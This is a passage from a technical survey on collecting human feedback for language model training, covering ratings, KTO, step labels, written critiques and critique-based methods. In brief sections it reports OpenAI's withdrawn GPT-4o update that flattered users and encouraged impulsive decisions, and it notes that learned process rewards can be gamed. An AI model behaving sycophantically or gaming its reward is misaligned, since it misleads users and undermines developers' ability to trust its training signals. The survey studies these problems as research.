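| Equal ratings, but one response preferred | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but neither preferred | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Gave opposite verdicts | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these cases involve a tie in one format, which is a milder problem than a reversal. Still, people's verdicts matched for 40.6% of pairs, not much better than the roughly 33% expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. When people picked a winner in both formats, they picked different winners about a third of the time.

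Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators. One annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for near misses. The responses in each pair were also close in quality, since both came from the same model. But in some cases the format clearly changed what people paid attention to. For one pair, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who gave ratings marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

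HelpSteer2-Preference found closer agreement between ratings and comparisons, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference for one response over another and the difference in their helpfulness scores. The annotators scored both responses and then compared them in the same task, so they had reason to be consistent. Even so, 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores had a clear winner in the comparison. A five-point scale is too coarse to show small differences, and developers who turn ratings into pairs lose the ties. When Wang and colleagues did this for DPO, they lost about 29% of the HelpSteer2 training pairs.

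Ratings and comparisons complement each other. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7 on RewardBench, slightly better than the 93.0 from ratings alone.

The format people use to evaluate models also affects which one appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged these against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the responses instead, the ratings model improved Alpaca's result by 5 points and the comparisons model by 4.3.

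The reversal is too small to mean much, because a win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. The disappearance of a 6-point lead is more important. A developer who tests a new format only with comparisons may therefore be favoring models trained on comparisons.

### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs up or down is the simplest rating, and many products already collect it. DPO needs pairs of outputs, so it can't learn from a single thumbs up. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a loss that needs only one output labeled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

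As in DPO, the implied reward of an output is r = log(policy probability / starting probability). KTO compares it with a reference point z, the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model . The value of an output is then

- w₊ · sigmoid(c · (r − z)) if the label is good,
- w₋ · sigmoid(c · (z − r)) if the label is bad,

and the loss is the weight (w₊ or w₋) minus this value. The constant c, usually about 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. Suppose both weights are 1, z is 2 and r is 12, which for an output of 200 words means that the policy makes each word about 6% more probable than the starting model did. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the loss is 0.27 after a thumbs up and 0.73 after a thumbs down. The policy can't do well by raising the probability of everything, because z would rise too. Computing z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with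 outputs that belong to other prompts in the same batch.

The two weights are useful when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, w₊ would be 10 to 15 if w₋ is 1. If avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxic language, the bad examples should have more weight.

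In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it received each pair as two separate labels. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, one model got 53.5% right after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when it used only one response per prompt, so that no pairs remained. On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the single-response version matched DPO with 72% less data. It won 63.1% of the time against reference answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples.

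These labels came from existing comparisons, with winners counted as good and losers as bad. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be less informative because users choose when to give them. The method also follows the psychology less closely than its name suggests. Prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but the default settings weight both equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge bets.

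KTO suits feedback that is already labeled good or bad, especially if one label is rare. If the feedback comes in pairs, the choice between KTO and DPO depends on how noisy the pairs are. KTO makes its largest updates when r is close to z and very small ones when r is far from it. If c is 0.1, a "good" output with a reward 60 below z has about 1% of the effect it would have at z. This helps if the label is a mistake, but it's harmful if the output is good and the policy hasn't learned to write it yet. DPO makes larger updates for pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. DPO should therefore work better on clean, consistent pairs, and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones. Researchers have since used KTO for more specialized purposes, such as improving factual accuracy in reasoning models in *MR-Align* (2025).

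### Marked passages

One score for a long answer gives the policy little idea of which sentence to change. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark the errors. Annotators read answers that a small model had written from source passages, and looked for three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, judged for each part of a sentence;
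- false or unverifiable claims, judged for each sentence;
- missing information, judged for the whole answer.

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore attached rewards to sentences and parts of sentences instead of the exact words marked. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During PPO training, they multiplied each reward by a chosen weight, gave it to the policy at the end of the text it applied to, and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

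In one illustration, a model wrongly answers that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, the second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. With equal weights, the false sentence totals −0.2 and the true one +0.8. A reward model trained on comparisons gives the whole answer −0.35, which penalizes the true sentence as well.

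Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer, about as long as they took to make six comparisons among four answers. The policy trained on marked errors did better on all three kinds of error than the one trained on comparisons, in both human and automatic evaluation. Annotators also agreed with each other more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

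A second experiment tested frequent rewards on their own by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to be less toxic. The rewards came from an automatic toxicity detector instead of human marks. Each sentence's reward was the text's toxicity score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence, and to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text. Sentence rewards also damaged fluency less. Both versions used the same detector, so the larger drop came from identifying where in the text the toxicity was.

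The method's main difficulty is choosing the weights. Wu and colleagues found that a policy that scores higher on one of the three reward models can score lower on another. Changing the weights let them produce different styles of answer, which is useful if developers know what they want. CH-Wang and colleagues later avoided the weights by training on pairs of rewrites.

### Labels for reasoning steps

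Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, which makes them easier to mark than essays. Early projects asked people to find the first serious mistake in a solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes this design as counting every step before the mistake as correct and every later step as incorrect. A process reward model then learns to predict each step's label. The penalty in training is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label.

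The best-known dataset is PRM800K, from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 math problems. People could also label a step neutral, so the researchers could decide later how to treat ambiguous cases. About 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). For the rest, people labeled the new wrong solutions that the current reward model ranked highest, because solutions with obvious errors would have done little to improve it.

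Few later projects could afford human labels on this scale, so researchers looked for automatic ones. A common approach is to let the model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used such labels for models that write software tests. The researchers inspected 450 labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%.

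An AI model can also judge the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for models that search for information before answering, and the researchers' own labels agreed with the AI's 84% of the time. In a second check, with a stronger AI model, agreement was high for final answers (0.82, where 0 is chance), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning made up only 10% of the steps checked, but it is the part step labels were originally meant to improve.

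Formal tools avoid this subjectivity where they apply. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labeled steps with a logic solver and a proof assistant, and *LeanPRM* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to train a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels are more reliable, but a model trained on them still only predicts whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models can be gamed like other learned rewards, and proposes checking each step with a program during training instead. Such checks work well for steps with a precise specification, but less well for judging whether an agent's search was a good idea.

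### Yes-or-no questions about principles

Most tasks have no proof checker, but people can often say whether an answer meets a particular requirement. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reward models on yes-or-no questions such as "Is the information accurate?" or "Is the code readable?" They used yes-or-no questions rather than a longer scale because raters struggle to agree on whether an answer is, for example, concise or very concise.

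No suitable dataset existed, so they made one from the written comments in HelpSteer3. The steps were:

1. A language model read each comment and listed the principles it mentioned, whether the response met them, and the words in the comment that supported this.
2. The researchers removed principles whose supporting words did not appear in the comment, along with the 13.8% that a response met only partially.
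3. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar.

The last step reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same thing. A majority of three people agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of the 126 examples checked. The strict filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards any fault that only one careful annotator noticed.

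The reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle and predicts yes or no. Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so an 80% chance of yes gives a reward of 1.39. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the model scored 83.6, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. On JudgeBench, which focuses on correctness, it scored 76.3 and the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.9.

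Part of this advantage came from telling the model which principle mattered for each category of test question. When it had to use accuracy for every category, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, which narrowed its lead over the Bradley–Terry model. Developers will therefore benefit less if they don't know what a task requires. Lists of such questions can also serve as rubrics for AI judges.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B, an open model. With yes-or-no rewards, its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 with rewards from the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison is not quite even, because the yes-or-no rewards came from a version that reasons before answering, which takes over 100 times as long. That version was better than the simpler one at judging correctness but worse at judging qualities such as clarity and repetition.

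### Feedback from deployed products

Products can collect far more judgments from users than paid annotators can provide, but the standard each user applied is usually unknown. Early datasets treated highly upvoted answers on question-and-answer sites as preferred. Wang and colleagues point out that the top answer on a math forum is usually the most correct, while on some Reddit forums it is the funniest. A thumbs up in a chat product shows only that someone liked the answer at that moment, though users' written replies can reveal more about their reasons.

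This was part of the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* a few days after withdrawing the update. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem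 in combination. This account suggests that the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy, but doesn't show that it would have caused it alone.

A better loss function would probably not have prevented this. KTO can tolerate random mistakes in the labels, but users' preference for agreement pushes many labels in the same direction. Collecting more labels only reinforces that bias in the reward model. Centering each user's scores wouldn't help either, because the bias affects which answers a user likes, not just how generously they score.

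OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial was not an independent check on the thumbs data, because both measured whether people liked the answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

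## Collecting written critiques and corrections

A thumbs down shows that someone disliked an answer but not what was wrong with it. Critiques and corrections can supply that detail if the person notices the fault and describes it clearly. People often praise an answer in general terms or overlook its worst error, so developers need careful instructions and a lot of checking to get written feedback they can use.

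### The HelpSteer3 collection

The largest well-documented public effort of this kind comes from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting comments and edits from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. One contractor, Scale AI, recruited people for general, science and coding prompts, and another, Translated, covered 13 languages other than English. Science and coding annotators needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a range of mostly open models wrote two new responses to each.

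The work had four steps:

1. Three to five annotators each wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences on a response. The comment had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so it also served as a rating.
2. The researchers kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most, because early checks suggested that an annotator who disagreed sharply with the rest was usually mistaken. They dropped the response if even these three were far apart.
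3. A different group of annotators edited the response to follow the comments, and wrote a summary of their changes.
4. A language model checked which comments the summary addressed, and the researchers removed the comments that the editor had apparently ignored.

Annotators commented on both responses before submitting either comment, which discouraged them from being too harsh about small flaws. They could look up facts online but could not use language models. The researchers skipped editing when most annotators had rated a response perfectly helpful or not helpful, since a perfectly helpful response needs no changes and an unhelpful one needs a complete rewrite.

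Editing caused more trouble than commenting. At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. When the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to do more work, while a commenter loses nothing by raising it. The unfaithful edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Annotators later redid these tasks, and the new edits added 33 characters on average. The researchers kept both versions for 3,274 responses as examples of good and bad editing.

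The finished dataset has 81,642 responses with comments and 14,461 corrected responses. Comments average 438 characters and are longest for code (519 characters), where annotators could point to concrete problems. Editing made code answers about 35% longer, probably because editors added explanations and handled special cases. The dataset is of little use for long documents, because annotators skipped prompts of more than 4,000 words and those that needed answers of more than 2,000 words.

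### SLF5K, an earlier and simpler collection

SLF5K, the dataset used in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, covers a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. A model wrote three summaries of each post. One annotator compared two of them, critiqued the third and then wrote an ideal summary from scratch.

| | HelpSteer3 | SLF5K |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Over 7,000 | 31 |
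| Critiques kept per output | 3 | 1 |
| Instruction | Assess overall helpfulness in 2 to 10 sentences | Describe the most important shortcoming as briefly as possible |
| Average critique | 438 characters | 20 tokens, or about 15 words |
| Improved version | Another person edits the output, following the comments | The same person writes a new summary |
| Size | 81,642 responses with critiques, 14,461 corrected | 5,000 posts for training and about 1,400 for development and testing |

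Asking annotators for only one fault works well when outputs are short. Annotators reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming of the summary. A long coding answer may have several serious faults, and this rule would leave all but one unrecorded.

About 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. A model that learns from them will therefore see many more examples of omissions than of false claims.

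The dataset and the human evaluations together cost $40,000, so the comparison, critique and ideal summary for each training post cost at most about $8 combined. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Text2Grad* (2025), which turns critiques into rewards for individual words.

### What makes a critique useful

A critique is most useful for training when it names the fault, locates it and implies a change. Summary A of the council's bridge vote read: "The council voted unanimously on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March." Two people might criticize it like this:

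| Critique | What a model can do with it |
|---|---|
| "This isn't very accurate." | Check every claim against the news item and guess which one the critic meant |
| "'Unanimously' is wrong, because the vote was 7 to 4." | Correct the vote and leave the rest alone |

An example from HelpSteer3 shows the same difference. A model answered the prompt "Tourism marriage" with a definition, eight key points and a list of destinations. One annotator called the answer mostly helpful and praised its coverage, which gave the editor nothing to change. Another also called it mostly helpful but objected that the point about "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. The good edit only removed that point. The bad edit also cut a point about the local economy and added unrequested advice about vendor prices and symbolic ceremonies.

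Comments without usable criticism are common enough to affect models trained on them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write similar comments, only about two in ten of its comments contained real suggestions. They got better results by generating more comments and choosing those with the most words such as "however", "lack" and "improve".

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much each level of detail helps. The experiment started with answers by o3, a strong OpenAI model, to 500 difficult prompts about code, math and logic. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, inserted an error into each answer. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini also wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Gemini and Qwen3-8B,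 an open model, then tried to improve the answers with or without this feedback.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even just saying that something was wrong helped, and each added detail improved the results further. Qwen3-8B, the much smaller model, gained most. Gemini 3 Flash could already fix most of the errors without feedback, but full feedback eliminated about two-thirds of those that remained. An AI judge decided whether each error was gone, and its verdicts agreed well with people's (a score of 0.81, where 0 is chance). However, the feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it always identified the fault correctly. Human critics sometimes point to the wrong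 thing, and a detailed but mistaken critique could do more harm than a vague one.

Some projects therefore ask critique writers to suggest a change. The summarization dataset in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2023) includes corrective instructions about factual errors. In an earlier version of the SLF5K study, the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and made sure to say how the summary should improve. Rewrites that used those critiques beat the original summaries 60.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for rewrites without critiques. With the freely worded critiques in SLF5K, the figures were 63.9% and 59.4%, an advantage of 4.5 points instead of about 10. The two studies also used different prompts and evaluators, so the wording of the critiques may explain only part of the difference.

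### Faults that people miss

Annotators can't critique a fault they don't notice, however clear their instructions are. OpenAI tried to solve this problem in two projects that gave human critics help from AI models. Both projects are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate critiques written by people. The models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including some that the summaries' writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. On most tasks they were also better at critiquing their own output, even though its flaws were harder to find. But the measurements suggested that even large models could detect some flaws that they left out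 of their critiques.

The second project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), moved to computer code and produced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4. To be able to tell whether a critique had found the real problem, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with a reward model and PPO.

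The human critics in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. An SLF5K critique took about one-sixteenth of that time, which shows how much the time needed for written feedback depends on the material.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80% of the time for code with inserted bugs, which resembled most of CriticGPT's training data. CriticGPT also found many more of the inserted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments. People also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The contractors were typical of those who worked on ChatGPT, so a team of specialists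 might have done better.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained both more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off when choosing among 28 candidate critiques of the same code. Each candidate received a score:

score = reward + m × number of passages criticized

A reward model assigns the reward, and m sets how strongly the choice favors thoroughness. Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and criticizes two passages, while another has a reward of 0.4 and criticizes five. With m at 0.1, the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, so the first critique is chosen. With m at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the second is chosen. A higher value makes sense when a missed bug would do serious harm and someone will check each report, but a lower one is safer if the critiques go straight into training.

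Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. These human-model teams found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also wrote more thorough critiques than people working without help. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added new ones, so they contributed mostly by filtering. A plausible-sounding invented bug can still mislead a person into a mistake they would not have made alone.

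More recent evidence suggests that AI critics are weakest where feedback is most needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better of two answers, only one of which had a planted error fixed. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% when it could fix the error only with feedback. So a model that misses an error while writing is also more likely to miss it while judging. This gives developers a reason to keep collecting critiques from people even when an AI critic finds more errors overall.

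### Critiques in users' conversations

Chatbot users write critiques without being asked, for example when they reply that the code still crashes or that the answer left out half of the question. Developers don't have to pay annotators for these comments, which concern faults that mattered to someone with a real task. Before using them, developers have to separate them from users' other messages.

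Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with a language model that read whole conversations in English and marked any feedback from the user. The model sorted complaints into four types:

- repeating or rephrasing the request;
- pointing out a mistake and correcting it;
- pointing out a mistake without correcting it;
- asking for clarification.

Many complaints are really new requests. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the original answer was not wrong, and most other users would not want the change. A second model therefore judged whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and kept 47.9% of the complaints. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

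*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses similar rules to turn users' replies into suggestions. A model ignores small talk and new questions, returns an empty list if the user is satisfied, and phrases each suggestion as something to do rather than something to avoid. Another prompt is then used to generate a revised answer that follows the suggestion.

Researchers disagree about whether user feedback is worth training on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls it a noisy learning signal. In one of its tests, a large model wrote new answers with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model scored the answers written without it higher.

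Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern but explain it differently. In 1,000 real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of complaints when given feedback, up from 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53%, up from 26%. Yet an AI judge that saw only the two answers preferred those written without feedback. When only the answer written with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen, with ties counted as errors.

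The real conversations are weak evidence for this explanation. An AI model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed only slightly with people's (0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be correct choices. The planted errors provide firmer evidence. The judge had almost always preferred the original answer to the version with a planted error, but for Gemini it chose the corrected answer over the faulty one in only 54.6% of cases. It could evidently spot an error when nothing else differed, but often missed the same kind of error when the answers also differed in style and structure. The judge seems to have favoured rewrites made without feedback because they contained more changes of style.

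These experiments tested rewriting, not training, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over. If it does, developers who let a general AI judge choose the training examples may discard many of the most useful corrections. They could instead ask the judge whether the specific complaint has been resolved. But the complaint may be wrong. If a user wrongly insists that the council's vote was unanimous, an answer that agrees will pass, and training on it would reward the same kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Developers also need to check the user's claim against a source where one exists.

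## Training a model directly on written critiques

After checking a critique, developers still need to use it to change the policy's probabilities. In the oldest method, a model revises the output as the critique suggests, and the policy is then trained on the revision but not on the text of the critique. Other methods use more of that text, for example by putting the critique in the prompt or measuring how it changes the probability of each word. Most of them need no separate reward model, though many rely on a program or an AI judge to check whether an answer is right.

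### Imitating rewrites

Researchers collected the SLF5K critiques for a method called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). It has four steps:

1. The policy writes an output, and a person critiques it.
2. A language model writes several new versions that follow the critique.
3. Developers select the best version, using an AI judge for summaries or tests for code.
4. They fine-tune the policy to produce that version from the original prompt alone.

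If a critic points out that the council's vote was 7 to 4, the model learns to write the revised summary, "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March," when given the news item. Training gives every word of that summary equal weight, so it doesn't show the model which change fixed the error.

ILF's early results were good for their time. In the SLF5K study, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on rewrites did better than one fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues then used ILF on short Python exercises and raised the success rate of a 6-billion-parameter code model by 10 percentage points. More recently, *Text2Grad* compared ILF with PPO, which learns from a single score per output. ILF did about as well as PPO on summaries and code, and slightly worse on general questions.

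### Rewarding rewrites

GRPO also wastes information when every output in a group fails. All the scores are then equal, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that after GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. When given step-by-step critiques of its failed attempts, the model solved 55% of these problems. It solved only 7% when told just that its answer was wrong, and no more when also given the correct final answer.

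Their method, Critique-GRPO, uses critiques to fill this gap:

1. The policy makes several attempts at a problem, and a program or an AI model scores and critiques each one.
2. If none is correct, the policy rewrites its attempts with the critiques in the prompt.
3. The researchers add some of the rewrites to the group, choosing correct ones where they exist, and subtract the average score of the enlarged group.
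4. They update the policy on first attempts and rewrites together, treating each rewrite as an answer to the original prompt.

If seven attempts fail and one rewrite succeeds, the average score is 1/8, so the rewrite gets +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. Without the rewrite, each failed attempt would get zero.

A correct rewrite often contains words that the policy would rarely write without the critique. If the objective used each word's probability p directly, a word with a probability of 1% would get a ninetieth of the push that a word at 90% gets. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces p with p / (p + γ), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.1, the two words get almost the same push.

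The Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.0% across eight reasoning benchmarks before training, 42.7% after the best version of GRPO and 47.1% after Critique-GRPO. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, averaged 64.5% after the best version of GRPO and 68.3% after Critique-GRPO. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, but Qwen3-8B still reached 68.1% when it wrote its own, so the policy wasn't simply copying a better model.

The critiques' wording explains only part of the gain. When the feedback was only "incorrect", the Qwen2.5 model still reached 44.6%, achieving a little under half of the improvement over GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Training on a randomly chosen rewrite added 0.6 points, choosing better rewrites added another 0.7, and the adjustment for rare words added 3.1. The adjustment requires rewrites, but developers who add critiques to GRPO and change nothing else should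 expect little improvement.

Researchers have since applied the same design beyond reasoning problems. In *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer explains what is wrong with a recommended product, and the policy recommends another. Training on both recommendations improved accuracy on three sets of Amazon reviews.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train on rewrites but compare them with the first attempts. For a prompt x, the training maximizes

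A · log P(rewrite | x), where A = score of the rewrite − average score of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is right and, after critiques, all four rewrites are right. Each rewrite would score zero if compared with the other rewrites, but it scores +0.75 when compared with the first attempts. This signal fades only when the policy succeeds without critiques. Strictly speaking, the formula should also correct for the rewrites having been generated from a different prompt, which included the critique. Song and colleagues found that this correction made training unstable and got better results without it.

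The paper calls this method self-distillation because the model, when shown the critique, produces training examples for the same model without it. The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, word for word, as an extra task during reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly on its first attempt, with no critique in the prompt, except in the last row, which gives story quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

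| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large for puzzles and small for math. Song and colleagues attribute this to how closely the test problems resemble the training problems, and the resemblance was close for the puzzles and stories. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole exchange of attempt, critique and rewrite. After this training, first attempts on Knights and Knaves were right only 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than with plain GRPO. The model had learned to use critiques when it had them, which doesn't help a user who wants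 a good answer the first time.

A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. It was about 30 times the size of the model being trained, so some of the improvement probably comes from the larger model's knowledge. The content of the critiques also mattered, because self-distillation worked much less well when the feedback stated only whether the answer was correct.

### From critiques to marked words

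A rewrite can change many words even if the critique was about one of them. Text2Grad concentrates the training on the phrases that the critique discusses. Unlike the other methods here, it trains a separate reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learns from GPT-4o's examples to critique an output and list its good and bad phrases. During PPO training, every word in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, every word in a bad phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.

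The next table compares Text2Grad with PPO and ILF on Llama models of the same size. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary, and the code column gives the average share of problems solved on four tests. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | Questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per output | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
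| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |
| Text2Grad, phrases marked without an explanation | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |

When GPT-4o marked phrases without first writing out its reasoning, the results for code and questions fell below those of ordinary PPO. Writing the critique evidently improves the marks, even though PPO uses only the marks. On general questions, GPT-4o had also marked only 46% of the words that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model missed 78% of the words that GPT-4o had marked.

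Marks work poorly for omissions such as summary A's missing bus detour, and omissions are the most common complaint in SLF5K. In an example from Text2Grad, the criticism is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The summary's existing words are penalized for something it left out. Marks also lose the correction, since a −1 on "unanimously" doesn't show that the vote was 7 to 4.

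### Critiques in the prompt

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the whole critique by making it part of the prompt. Developers collect outputs and critiques, place each critique before its original prompt, and fine-tune a "feedback-conditional policy" to produce the output that received that critique. Bad outputs are useful examples too, because the critiques label them as bad. After training, developers put favorable feedback in the prompt, and the policy writes an output to match.

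With enough data, the policy should learn the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

P(output | prompt, critique) ∝ P(output | prompt) · P(critique | prompt, output)

Suppose a model writes summary A 70% of the time and summary B 30%, and a critic calls A "accurate and complete" in 10% of cases and B in 80%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.07 for A and 0.24 for B, so a policy prompted with "accurate and complete" should write B about 77% of the time (0.24 out of 0.31).

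Luo and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with feedback from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. This raised its average on five math benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers raised it to 30.4%. In a second stage, the model repeatedly wrote answers to match favorable feedback, received new critiques of them and trained on the results. The average rose to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using scores from the same critic.

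This near-tie depends on the training settings, since a similar run with smaller batches of prompts reached 35.3%. The method also used information besides the written feedback. In the first stage, the researchers kept only problems with both correct and incorrect answers, and they used numerical scores to decide which feedback counted as favorable.

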